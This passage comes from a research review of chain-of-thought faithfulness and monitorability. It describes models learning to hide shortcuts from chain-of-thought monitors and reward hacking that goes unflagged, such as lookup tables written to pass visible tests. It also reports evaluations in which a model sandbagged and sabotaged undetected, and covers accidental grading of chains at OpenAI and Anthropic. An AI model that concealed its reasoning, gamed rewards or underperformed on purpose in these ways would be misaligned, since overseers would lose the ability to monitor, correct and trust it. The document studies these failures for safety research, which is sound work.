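No run with the bonus scored higher than the untrained model. The average was higher with the bonus than without it, but the accuracy runs differed by 18 points, so three runs of each kind are too few to establish an effect. The bonus did not improve the decisions either.

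The reward could fail because it does not control for content, but Mendi and Bent do not show that the policy exploited this flaw. They report that the behaviour the bonus targeted did not increase, which could also mean that training hardly affected it. In their original setup, all the responses earned the same reward in roughly 15 of every 16 groups, leaving GRPO little to learn from. A fairer test would need both a content-controlled reward and groups with more varied rewards.

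The model's stated reason for speaking did come to match the dataset's category more often, rising from 37.8% of the time before training to 42.5% after training for accuracy and 47.4% with the bonus. This would not make the chain more faithful, because the model may state the right reason without having acted on it. The figures are also unreliable, since two people who labelled the stated reasons chose the same category only 38% of the time.

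### Rewarding disclosure of what changed the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward chains that let a reader predict how the model would answer a changed question. In their main experiments, they add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and run the model with and without it. A second model, the simulator, sees the cued question, the chain and the answer, then predicts the answer without the cue. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right, so it must disclose the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer and must not claim influence when it did not. The model is not penalised for following the cue.

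In the circle problem with the leaked answer, a clean derivation would lead the simulator to predict that the model would answer 25π without the note. If the model would fail without it, the prediction is wrong and the derivation counts as unfaithful, even though every step is valid. If the model would still reach 25π, the derivation counts as faithful, even if the model used the note. The test detects whether information changed the answer, which is narrower than whether the model used it.

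When a chain misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes faithful chains more probable and unfaithful ones less probable. Hase and Potts measure success with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × (1 − false alarm rate))

A model whose chains always reported following the cue would have a G-mean of 0, because its false alarm rate would be 100%. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, training gpt-oss-120b raised the share of influenced answers caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%, for a G-mean of about 92%. Across four datasets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw the answers but not the chains did about as well after training as before, so the gain came from the chains.

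The same simulator supplied the training signal and did the testing, but it had to predict the answer the model had given, which is a firmer standard than a judge's opinion of the text. The trained chains also state the influence in plain language. In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's donut was wrong and suggests that it was not. The trained model argues that it was wrong, then writes that it will "adjust my response to align with your perspective", which a different reader could easily understand.

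The improvement also extended to cues absent from training. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the G-mean for new cues reached 81% with rewriting, compared with about 67% when the model learned only from its own sampled chains. A smaller model trained on the same questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. Accuracy usually fell by only one or two points.

Two other tests had much weaker results:

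- **Cues against an answer.** For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer. For cues that discouraged one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, it rose only from 53% to 57%.
- **Related questions.** The researchers also trained models on general changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy improved by about two points. On two of the four datasets, this happened because the answers became more predictable, not because the chains became more informative.

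Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on cues and training on related questions. The models seem to have learned to disclose a certain kind of influence, which is useful but much narrower than learning to explain their answers faithfully in general. The method also doesn't test whether the rest of the chain affects the answer. In the donut example, the statement about the user's opinion is informative even if the argument before it did not affect the answer.

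Causal attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, could provide another signal from outside the text. *Truthful or Fabricated?*, a 2025 paper by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov cited by Hase and Potts, uses it to reduce reward hacking in explanations. In principle, this signal could identify a chain that never mentions the note its answer depended on.

### Whether gains carry over to other measures

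In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether training on one measure of faithfulness improves others. They sample several chains of thought for each question, score them on one measure and pair the highest-scoring chain with the lowest-scoring one. They then fine-tune the model on the better chain or apply DPO to the pair. They use three models with four to eight billion parameters and two datasets, OpenBookQA (science questions) and LogiQA (logic questions).

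The researchers trained on two kinds of measure. For the *contextual* measures, they edit the chain by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it, then record how much the answer's probability changes. For the *parametric* measure, they alter the model's weights to remove the knowledge behind one step, then check whether the answer changes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Combinations that improved |
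|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Contextual | 24 of 30 on OpenBookQA, 23 of 25 on LogiQA |
| Contextual | Parametric | 40 of 48 over both datasets |
| One contextual edit | Other contextual edits | 45 of 72 on OpenBookQA, 51 of 72 on LogiQA |

If training had no effect on the other measures, about half the combinations would improve by chance. The combinations are not independent, because many share a model or a training run, but the transfer between the two kinds of measure looks real. The gains were small, averaging 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with ordinary fine-tuning on measures with a maximum of 1. Scores also generally rose on CC-SHAP, an attribution measure that requires too much computation to use in training. It compares the parts of the question that influenced the chain with those that influenced the answer.

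Transfer was less reliable among the contextual edits, and results for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA suggest why. Higher scores are better for the first three edits, while the ideal score for paraphrasing is 0.

| Model | Cut short | Mistake added | Filler | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on added mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
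| Trained on cutting short, merged with a model trained on filler | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Merging, which adds together the weight changes from two trained models, tripled the score on the measure that cuts the chain short but made the answers less stable under paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues suggest that the measures are in tension, because three give higher scores for sensitivity to changes and one for stability. One would also expect this pattern if the model had become more sensitive to any disturbance, including changes in wording that should not matter. *Why2Speak* has the same ambiguity, and paraphrasing partly controls for it.

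These measures reveal little about a basis that the chain omits. Removing the knowledge behind a written step cannot reveal information that no step contains, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They also left out tests that plant a hint and check whether the chain mentions it, because the results depend on how one identifies a mention. A model could therefore come to rely more on its written steps while still concealing its use of a leaked answer.

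### Which targets narrow the gap

The table compares the evidence from measures outside each training signal.

| Training target | Independent evidence | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Passing VeriCoT | Better answers from filtering, little change from DPO | Unknown |
| Steps within the evidence (FaithRL) | Fewer wrong answers, more steps that match reference solutions | Unknown |
| Plans, citations and support (CRAFT) | Better answers, human checks and a judge held out of one run | Unknown |
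| Dependence on the chain (*Why2Speak*) | No gain once filler serves as a control | None detected |
| Predicting answers without a cue | New cues and datasets, but the same kind of test | Better disclosure of similar cues |
| One measure of faithfulness at a time | Small gains on most other measures | Slightly more dependence on the chain |

Rewards for structure and support can make a chain of reasoning sounder and easier to check, and there is good evidence that CRAFT does this. But although the reasoning becomes more convincing, readers have no better reason to think that it produced the answer.

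Counterfactual simulation training narrows the gap most clearly, because it compares the chain of thought with what the model does without the cue. However, developers have to know which influence to remove, and the method's weak results on discouraging cues show that a model trained to disclose one kind of influence may not disclose even a closely related kind.

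## How training can remove the basis of an answer from the visible reasoning

Counterfactual simulation training rewards a model for disclosing what changed its answer. Penalising a disclosure gives the model an incentive not to disclose. It can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour, or by keeping the behaviour and leaving it out of its chain of thought, which is called obfuscated reasoning.

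### When leaving out the shortcut pays

Suppose a model can do a task honestly or take a shortcut, such as copying a leaked answer. Honest work sometimes fails and earns a reward of 0.6 on average, while the shortcut always earns 1.0. The developers add a text check that deducts 0.5 if the chain of thought mentions the shortcut.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
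| Shortcut, stated in the chain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not stated | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

As intended, the deduction makes the shortcut earn less than honest work when the chain states it, but the shortcut still earns 1.0 when the chain doesn't mention it.

Early in training, the model may rarely use the shortcut without stating it. Suppose half its reasoning chains show honest work, 49.9% state the shortcut, and 0.1% use it without stating it. If training compares chains in groups of eight, only about one group in 125 contains an unstated shortcut. The other groups compare honest work only with the stated shortcut, and honest work scores higher. After a short run, the developers would see more honest work and might conclude that the check is effective.

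We can illustrate a possible effect of continued training with a simple calculation. Each round multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e^reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Rounds | Honest work | Shortcut stated | Shortcut unstated | Any shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 37.4% | 0.9% | 38.3% |
| 10 | 67.7% | 24.9% | 7.4% | 32.3% |
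| 15 | 49.3% | 11.0% | 39.8% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 14.1% | 1.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

Honest work peaks near round 10. The unstated shortcut starts 500 times rarer than honest work, but its frequency relative to honest work grows by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5, each round, so it overtakes honest work after round 15. Making it ten times rarer at the start would delay the overtaking by only about six rounds. Real training is less predictable. It can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the samples, so a model that never leaves the shortcut out of its reasoning may never learn to do so. A drift penalty can also slow the growth of rare behaviour.

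A monitor that reads the chains can count only the stated shortcuts. That number falls throughout, even as total shortcut use rises from 32% to 86%. Any measure that counts statements misses what the model leaves unstated. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the company's flagship model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, but the figures cover only reasoning stated in the chain.

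A larger deduction would not help, because chains that use the shortcut without mentioning it never receive the deduction. Without any deduction, the shortcut would spread sooner, reaching 98% of chains by round 10, but nearly all of those chains would still mention it. In this example, the check delays the spread of the shortcut, but developers later lose the written evidence that the model is using it.

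OpenAI showed in 2025 that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can produce chains of thought with bad behaviour that the monitor cannot detect, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025).

### How rewards on the output reach the chain

Drori and colleagues show that training can cause obfuscated reasoning in two ways even when monitors read only the model's output. OpenAI proposed this restriction as a remedy, which keeps the chain from directly affecting the reward.

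The first mechanism is generalisation. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may come to make its chain of thought look safe too.

The second cause is how training assigns credit. The model writes its output after the chain and conditions on it, so a safe-looking chain can make a safe-looking output more likely. Suppose that 60% of outputs reveal the shortcut when the chain mentions it, and only 20% do when the chain omits it. If an output check deducts 0.5 for revealing the shortcut, the average deduction is 0.3 when the chain mentions it and 0.1 when the chain omits it. Omitting the shortcut from the chain therefore raises the average reward by 0.2, even though no check reads the chain. An optimiser that gives every token the advantage of the whole response will reinforce chains that omit the shortcut.

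Drori and colleagues introduce two mitigations for these problems. They report a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that developers can improve either monitorability or task performance without giving up any of the other. This does not imply that obfuscation disappears, and they conclude that keeping chains of thought monitorable is harder than people had thought.

### Silent hacking under a misspecified reward

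Chains of thought can also fail to show the basis of an output when nothing in the reward discourages disclosure. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models (20 to 120 billion parameters) on three tasks. They trained each model once with a reward that matched the task and once with a misspecified reward that favoured something else. Both rewards depended only on the output.

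A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then acted as the monitor. It read the task and the chain, but not the output, and judged whether the model that wrote the chain was pursuing the stated task. The score in the table below is the share of chains it flagged from models with the wrong reward, multiplied by the share it did not flag from models with the right one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25. The scores are averaged over the three models.

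| Task | What the wrong reward favoured | Hacking with the right reward | Hacking with the wrong reward | Monitor's score | Score after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Scoring two equally good responses | Preferring Gemini's over Claude's | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | Passing some tests but not all | 14% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

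On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking responses. In the word-limit task, some outputs were three times too long, although the chains mainly discussed staying within the limit. In some of the coding runs, the chains shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only where the chain contained something useful, such as a draft of the program.

Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reason mainly about what is in the prompt, while training changes what they produce. If so, "removed" is the wrong word for many of these cases, because the models had no reward for writing the basis down and may never have done so. When the researchers took the word limit out of the prompt, the average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23, which weakens the objection that the word-limit reward is artificial because it directly contradicts the instruction. Only the largest model became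 easier to monitor without the limit, because its chains listed the many topics it planned to cover.

Their remedy is to train the model to reason about the reward itself. After an ordinary training run, another language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most raises the untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then train again from the beginning, with the description in the prompt for half the chains, but update the model as if it had seen only the original prompt. The model thus learns to reason about the reward without the description.

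The monitor then caught 85% of the hacking responses instead of 18%. The models still hacked 79% of the time, compared with 87% before, so the remedy mostly made the hacking visible. It also caused false alarms, especially in the scoring task, where the monitor flagged models trained on the right reward and the average score of 0.27 was hardly better than chance.

Making a chain easier to monitor doesn't always make it more influential. An untrained model hacked 28 percentage points more often when it continued from the new coding chains than from the old ones. But in the word-limit task, the old and new chains led to hacking at nearly the same rate, although only the new ones stated the goal openly.

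### Hints that models never met in training

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes the missing element as a failure of *completeness*. If P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer, a complete chain satisfies:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

A chain of reasoning is complete if, once a reader knows it, the prompt provides almost no further information about the model's answer. If the prompt contains a leaked answer that changes the model's response but doesn't appear in the chain, the prompt still provides information, so the chain is incomplete.

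Incomplete chains appeared under ordinary answer rewards in two of the paper's experiments. In one, a small model did arithmetic with a hint in the prompt that was right 75% of the time. Accuracy levelled off near 75%, and the model increasingly followed wrong hints, but its chains seldom contained the hinted value. That measure is loose, because a chain that does the arithmetic without using the hint also produces the hinted value when the hint is right. A better test compared the effects of changing the hint in the prompt and changing it in the chain. As training went on, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect.

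In the other experiment, models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected results. Nearly all the programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones, and the models almost never mentioned the tables in their chains of thought.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then tested checkpoints from the run on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints added. The share of hint-following responses that acknowledged the hint fell over the course of training, so later checkpoints were harder to monitor, even though the training had included no shortcut to hide and no monitor. The title of a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues, which Yan and Hewitt also cite, states that obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen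 tasks. Tests limited to the training tasks may therefore miss some of the loss of monitorability.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes changing how the model learns rather than the reward. In its most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the chain contribute directly to the weight updates, so training has less opportunity to strengthen a direct route from prompt to answer. In the mathematics experiment, this left accuracy unchanged and kept the hint visible in about 90% of the responses that used it, but the model still followed wrong hints about as often as with ordinary training. In the programming task, the method also exposed the lookup tables without preventing them. Another method, which blocks only part of the learning signal, helped with arithmetic but left the lookup tables unmentioned.

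These methods avoid rewarding a chain for satisfying a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that training for monitorability could teach a model to write chains that look easy to monitor while it keeps the ability to conceal its reasoning. According to the paper, no training objective can rule this out, but leaving out a monitor's feedback at least avoids giving the model a particular monitor to evade.

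### Inclination and need

How easily training can remove text from a chain of thought depends on whether the model needs that text to reach its answer or would give the same answer without it.

If a model left out steps it needs, such as the partial products in a long multiplication, it would get fewer answers right, so the task reward discourages leaving them out. But the model can omit a sentence acknowledging a leaked answer without losing accuracy, so even a slightly higher reward for the omission can be enough to train the model to omit it.

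The experiments above mostly tested whether models were inclined to state the basis of their answers. Copying a hint, exceeding a word limit and preferring one company's responses take little reasoning, so the experiments show how easily a basis can go unstated when the model can act on it directly. They do not show that training can remove the written steps from a problem that the model can solve only by writing them out.

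Results from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fit this distinction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when evaluators pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, although well-hidden reasoning would be hard to find. It also suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that require less reasoning. This is what one would expect if a model's reasoning stays visible when it has to write that reasoning out to complete the task.

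The protection may weaken as models improve, because a stronger model can do more before it needs to write anything. A change in architecture could also weaken it. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means passing information through the same layers repeatedly. If that is right, Astra can do more computation between written words, and less of its work has to appear in the visible reasoning.

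### From monitors to step-level verifiers

A monitor typically penalises signs of bad behaviour, whereas a step-level verifier penalises bad arguments. The following argument from monitors to step-level verifiers is an inference, not an experimental result.

A validity check should give low scores to guesses, recalled answers and leaps, such as "I think I remember that this one is 12" or "the pattern probably continues". These steps support a conclusion poorly, but they may accurately report where the answer came from. If the policy replaces them with a valid argument for the same answer, its score rises whether or not it has stopped guessing. The guess can then disappear from the text while still determining the answer. In the terms of the earlier example, derivation is the honest work, an admitted guess is the stated shortcut, and an argument for an unmentioned guess is the unstated shortcut.

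How much it matters that the basis is hidden depends on how easily the model can find an argument for an answer it already has. Suppose a user asks for a prime factor of 8,633 and the model recalls 89. It can write "89 × 97 = 8,633", which proves that 89 is a factor without revealing how the model found it. This omission does little harm because the reader can check the multiplication, and mathematicians often leave out how they discovered a proof.

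Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers, and an email in the prompt mentions that the manager's brother owns one of them. The brother's company delivers faster, but the other is cheaper. The model could give a valid argument for either choice, and a verifier could approve it. If the model made its choice because of the email but cited only speed or price, the company would not learn that the family connection had affected the decision.

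A step-level verifier may also create less pressure than a monitor does. It checks for a valid argument, and on hard problems the policy may be unable to produce one without doing the reasoning. In that case, penalising leaps could teach the policy to fill in the missing steps and use them. The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest this benefit.

Verifiers also differ in what they penalise. PARC treats the question as a premise, so it might accept a step that cites a note in the prompt, but a recalled answer would have no supporting premise. VeriCoT may supply a common-sense premise for a recalled fact. A PRM could react either way, depending on its training data. The most worrying combination is an answer reward that favours the shortcut and a verifier that penalises mentioning it. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that chains became obfuscated when the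 rewards for the chain and the output conflicted.

No known study directly tests this inference with a PRM or structural checker, although one may exist. The earlier experiments with PRMs and VeriCoT did not test what the answers depended on. Feng and colleagues obtained a higher pass rate with DPO, but the policy may have learned to write better arguments for answers it would have given anyway.

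The closest experiment is in *GRACE* (2026), which trained Qwen3 models to answer questions from a supplied context. When training rewarded only the task, the 1.7B model's answers improved, but its steps became less faithful to the context. Its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6 with one judge model and from 68.2 to 64.8 with another. For the 4B and 8B models, adding a process reward model that scored each step's faithfulness to the context improved both the answers and the judges' scores over the task reward alone.

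This result supports using PRMs, because without one the reasoning can become less grounded in its evidence. But the judges assessed whether the context supported the steps, and a policy could meet that standard with an argument it did not use to reach its answer. A direct test would train otherwise identical policies with and without the verifier, plant information that changes some of their answers, and compare how often their reasoning discloses it.

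### How much control models have over their chains

Evidence from early 2026 suggested that models were poor at hiding their reasoning on purpose. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word or writing only in lowercase. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

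Larger models had more control over their visible reasoning, but control decreased when models reasoned for longer. In one 7B model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but described the tasks as a proxy for real attempts at evasion.

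A little fine-tuning can increase this kind of control. In a research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found that it raised average compliance on a separate set of instructions from 2.9% to 8.8% across four open-weight models. The note also reports that compliance rose across OpenAI's releases, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. It does not show that the fine-tuned models became harder to monitor.

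Some of the low scores may also reflect habit. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that two open-weight models began their chains with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, which already breaks an instruction to write in capitals or in Spanish. When they prevented the usual openings and supplied an example, average compliance rose from 8% to 49% for Qwen3-32B and from 3% to 37% for OLMo-3.1-32B. A model can leave out information without changing its usual first word, so these tests may understate how much control it has later in its chain.

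The gains came mainly from instructions to add text or change its style. They were less consistent for instructions to leave something out, which are closer to the concern here. Across 12 models, those that were good at omitting words or first-person phrases tended to be slightly worse at adding and restyling. Their chains of thought also tended to be less informative on a test of whether a monitor could identify the physics theorems a model had used, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37. With so few models, these correlations are only suggestive. Omitting a word is also not the same as concealing an idea. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, a model solved a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without writing "uncertainty".

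Newer figures make the March results much less reassuring. Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety overview confirms the increase without giving percentages, and adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. But the overview also reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed the model to evade.

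Even a low score would not rule out the process in the shortcut example. The tests measure whether a model can change its chain on request, but training can select chains that happen to omit something even if the model can't omit it deliberately. Control may still matter, since Van Deventer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Haskins and colleagues in which it predicted how much models obfuscated after further training. But control can also fall while omissions increase. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made OpenAI's 7B test model much worse at following instructions about its chain, and similar training in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* made another 7B model less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed.

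## Accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic

The experiments described so far deliberately put pressure on chains of thought, mostly in small models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that they had accidentally graded the reasoning of commercial models. Their training runs were probably much larger than those in published experiments, but they put less pressure on the chains, because only a small share of the rewards could depend on the reasoning. The disclosures therefore offer some evidence about how much grading it takes to do damage.

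Neither company's policy was to grade reasoning during training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers against putting strong optimization pressure on chains of thought, and Anthropic says it tried not to influence them directly when training its recent models with reinforcement learning.

### The incidents

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. With Claude Opus 4, the chains of thought reached the oversight signal, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to prevent this. Anthropic (2025) covered Opus 4 in a pilot report on sabotage risk, which METR examined in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Redwood Research credits Anthropic and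 METR with clearing up the confusion.

Two technical errors then affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6. One exposed the chains of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The other went unnoticed for much longer and also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that reward code had access to the chains of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task). The affected episodes involved operating software through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

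Redwood Research contrasted these errors with OpenAI's apparent success in keeping its own models' chains of thought out of the reward. In May 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI found the mistake by running an automated detection system it had built on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that read a trajectory and gave it a score, which fed into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories.

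These percentages count the chains that could have affected the reward, which may be more than the number that did. A program that checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same reward with or without the chain, but a language model that judges the whole attempt might give a lower score if the chain states a plan to cheat. Anthropic says that in some cases the chains reached preference models, which learn to predict the responses people would prefer, so at least some of its rewards could have depended on what the chains contained.

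### How the monitorability score works

OpenAI's main evidence about how accidental grading affected its models is a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Guan and colleagues at the company. The score measures how accurately a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour. Van Deventer and colleagues give the monitor the chain of thought and some information about the task, but not the final answer.

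*Outcome-property* evaluations test whether the monitor can predict a feature of the output, such as cheating on a coding task. *Process* evaluations test whether it can identify steps the model took, such as using a particular theorem. *Intervention* evaluations test whether it can tell that something added to the prompt, such as a hint, influenced the answer.

For a simple yes-or-no property, the score is the square of the kind of G-mean that Hase and Potts used. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

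g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and specificity is 1 minus its false alarm rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72.

Sensitivity is harder to define for intervention evaluations, because a model that chose the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set out how Guan and colleagues handle this. Let p₁ be the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, and p₀ the rate without it. If the hint raises the rate, the smallest share of hinted answers that must be due to it is:

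R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The sensitivity is then:

sensitivity = min(1, share of those answers where the monitor detects the influence / R)

Suppose a model chooses option B 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. R is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75, so the hint must account for at least three quarters of the B answers given with it. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 45% of those answers, the sensitivity is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) multiplies this figure by the geometric mean of two measures of specificity to get the full score. If those measures are 0.95 and 0.85, their geometric mean is about 0.90 and the score is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

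The calculation favors the model, because the hint may also have influenced some answers the model would have given without it. In that case, the monitor should have caught more than 75%. Bürger and colleagues also doubt the specificity part, because this kind of experiment can seldom establish that a hint had no influence on a response. An apparent false alarm may therefore be a correct detection, so they report only the sensitivity.

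Sampling noise can also distort the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the public version of these evaluations to another model, samples 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it. It uses one set of responses to choose problems where the intervention has an effect and a fresh set to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour problems where the effect looked large by chance.

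A score that stays the same during training can be low throughout. Bürger and colleagues tested four open-weight models on hard classification tasks, including medical diagnosis. They selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a chain of thought, so the chain could not merely have justified an answer the model already had. In one diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses in these cases and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the chains almost never mentioned either.

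These results complicate the idea that reasoning stays visible when a model needs it. A model might need its chain to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. The chain is then necessary for the diagnosis but not for the influence a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues expect chains to become monitorable when the influence itself requires enough consecutive steps of computation, but their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

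### OpenAI's tests of the damage

OpenAI looked for an effect on the rewards and on the models. According to Redwood Research, it first compared graders that received the chain of thought with graders that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders without the chain whose prompts differed slightly. Any effect of the chain was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the prompt. For example, if rewording changed 3% of verdicts, it would be easy to miss a further 1% changed by the chain.

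OpenAI also found that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score. A repeated run is better evidence than a trend within one run, where other changes in training could offset any damage. But OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where damage to the chains of thought would presumably matter more.

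The monitorability score can register large changes. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage attributing this finding to OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. If those evaluations are much the same as the ones used for GPT-5.4, that model's steady score is good evidence against a large, general loss of monitorability.

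OpenAI also ran experiments that graded chains of thought on purpose. The properties it was studying, such as how confident the chain sounded, did not change under various amounts of reinforcement learning. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model. This is the most direct evidence about how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and Redwood Research finds it compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested. But other properties may change with much less training. A model might stop making one incriminating remark long before its general tone changes, because it can easily leave out the remark without affecting its work.

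Redwood Research's reviewer judges that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the concern that the incident would otherwise have raised about deploying the affected models. OpenAI had shared a draft of its post and, in response to criticism, revised it and added information that the reviewer needed to assess its main claims. Some reassurances still rested on evidence that OpenAI did not share. The reviewer considers the post reasonable for a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but unconvincing for one who assumes that OpenAI selected evidence in its own favour.

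### How a rare statement could disappear

Training could still remove something important that the tests were not designed to detect. In Redwood Research's example, a model refers to misaligned goals, such as seeking power, in 0.1% of the graded trajectories. The grader gives those trajectories a lower reward and otherwise ignores the chain of thought. The model learns not to mention these goals, and the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

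If the grader handles 1.5% of trajectories and 0.1% of those contain the statement, the affected share of all trajectories is:

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

That is 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the grader responded to 1% of the chains, a possibility the review also discusses.

The monitorability score could stay constant in this example because the evaluations test something else. A monitor might have to detect a hint or predict whether the output involves cheating, and the chain can still contain evidence of either after the model stops mentioning its goals. The statement is also so rare that it might never appear in an evaluation. In a sample of 30 responses, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, there is only about a 3% chance of finding a statement that appears in 0.1% of chains.

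Whether 150 penalised trajectories in every ten million could teach a model to omit the statement depends on the size of the whole run, which Redwood Research suggests might have been ten trillion tokens. At that size, a grader that responded to 1% of the chains would affect 1.5 billion tokens, and one that responded to 0.1% would affect 150 million. According to the review, even a tiny fraction of such a run could exceed the training in most studies of how quickly monitorability declines. Correcting the multiplication makes the margin ten times smaller but does not by itself refute this argument.

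This way of counting assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion. If the chain's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth of the reward's ordinary variation, ten thousand such trajectories should change the chains about as much as one trajectory in which the chain accounts for all the variation. Redwood Research expects this for a simple optimiser that makes small updates, but it may not hold under GRPO, which can scale up even a slight difference in reward within a group.

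The review also considers a grader that responds weakly to many kinds of content, for example by changing its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. Redwood Research expects the monitorability score to detect such pressure before it becomes dangerous, because the damage would probably be more general. To estimate how much of the reward depended on the chain of thought, it suggests measuring the average difference between rewards given with and without the chain, then dividing by the standard deviation of rewards during training.

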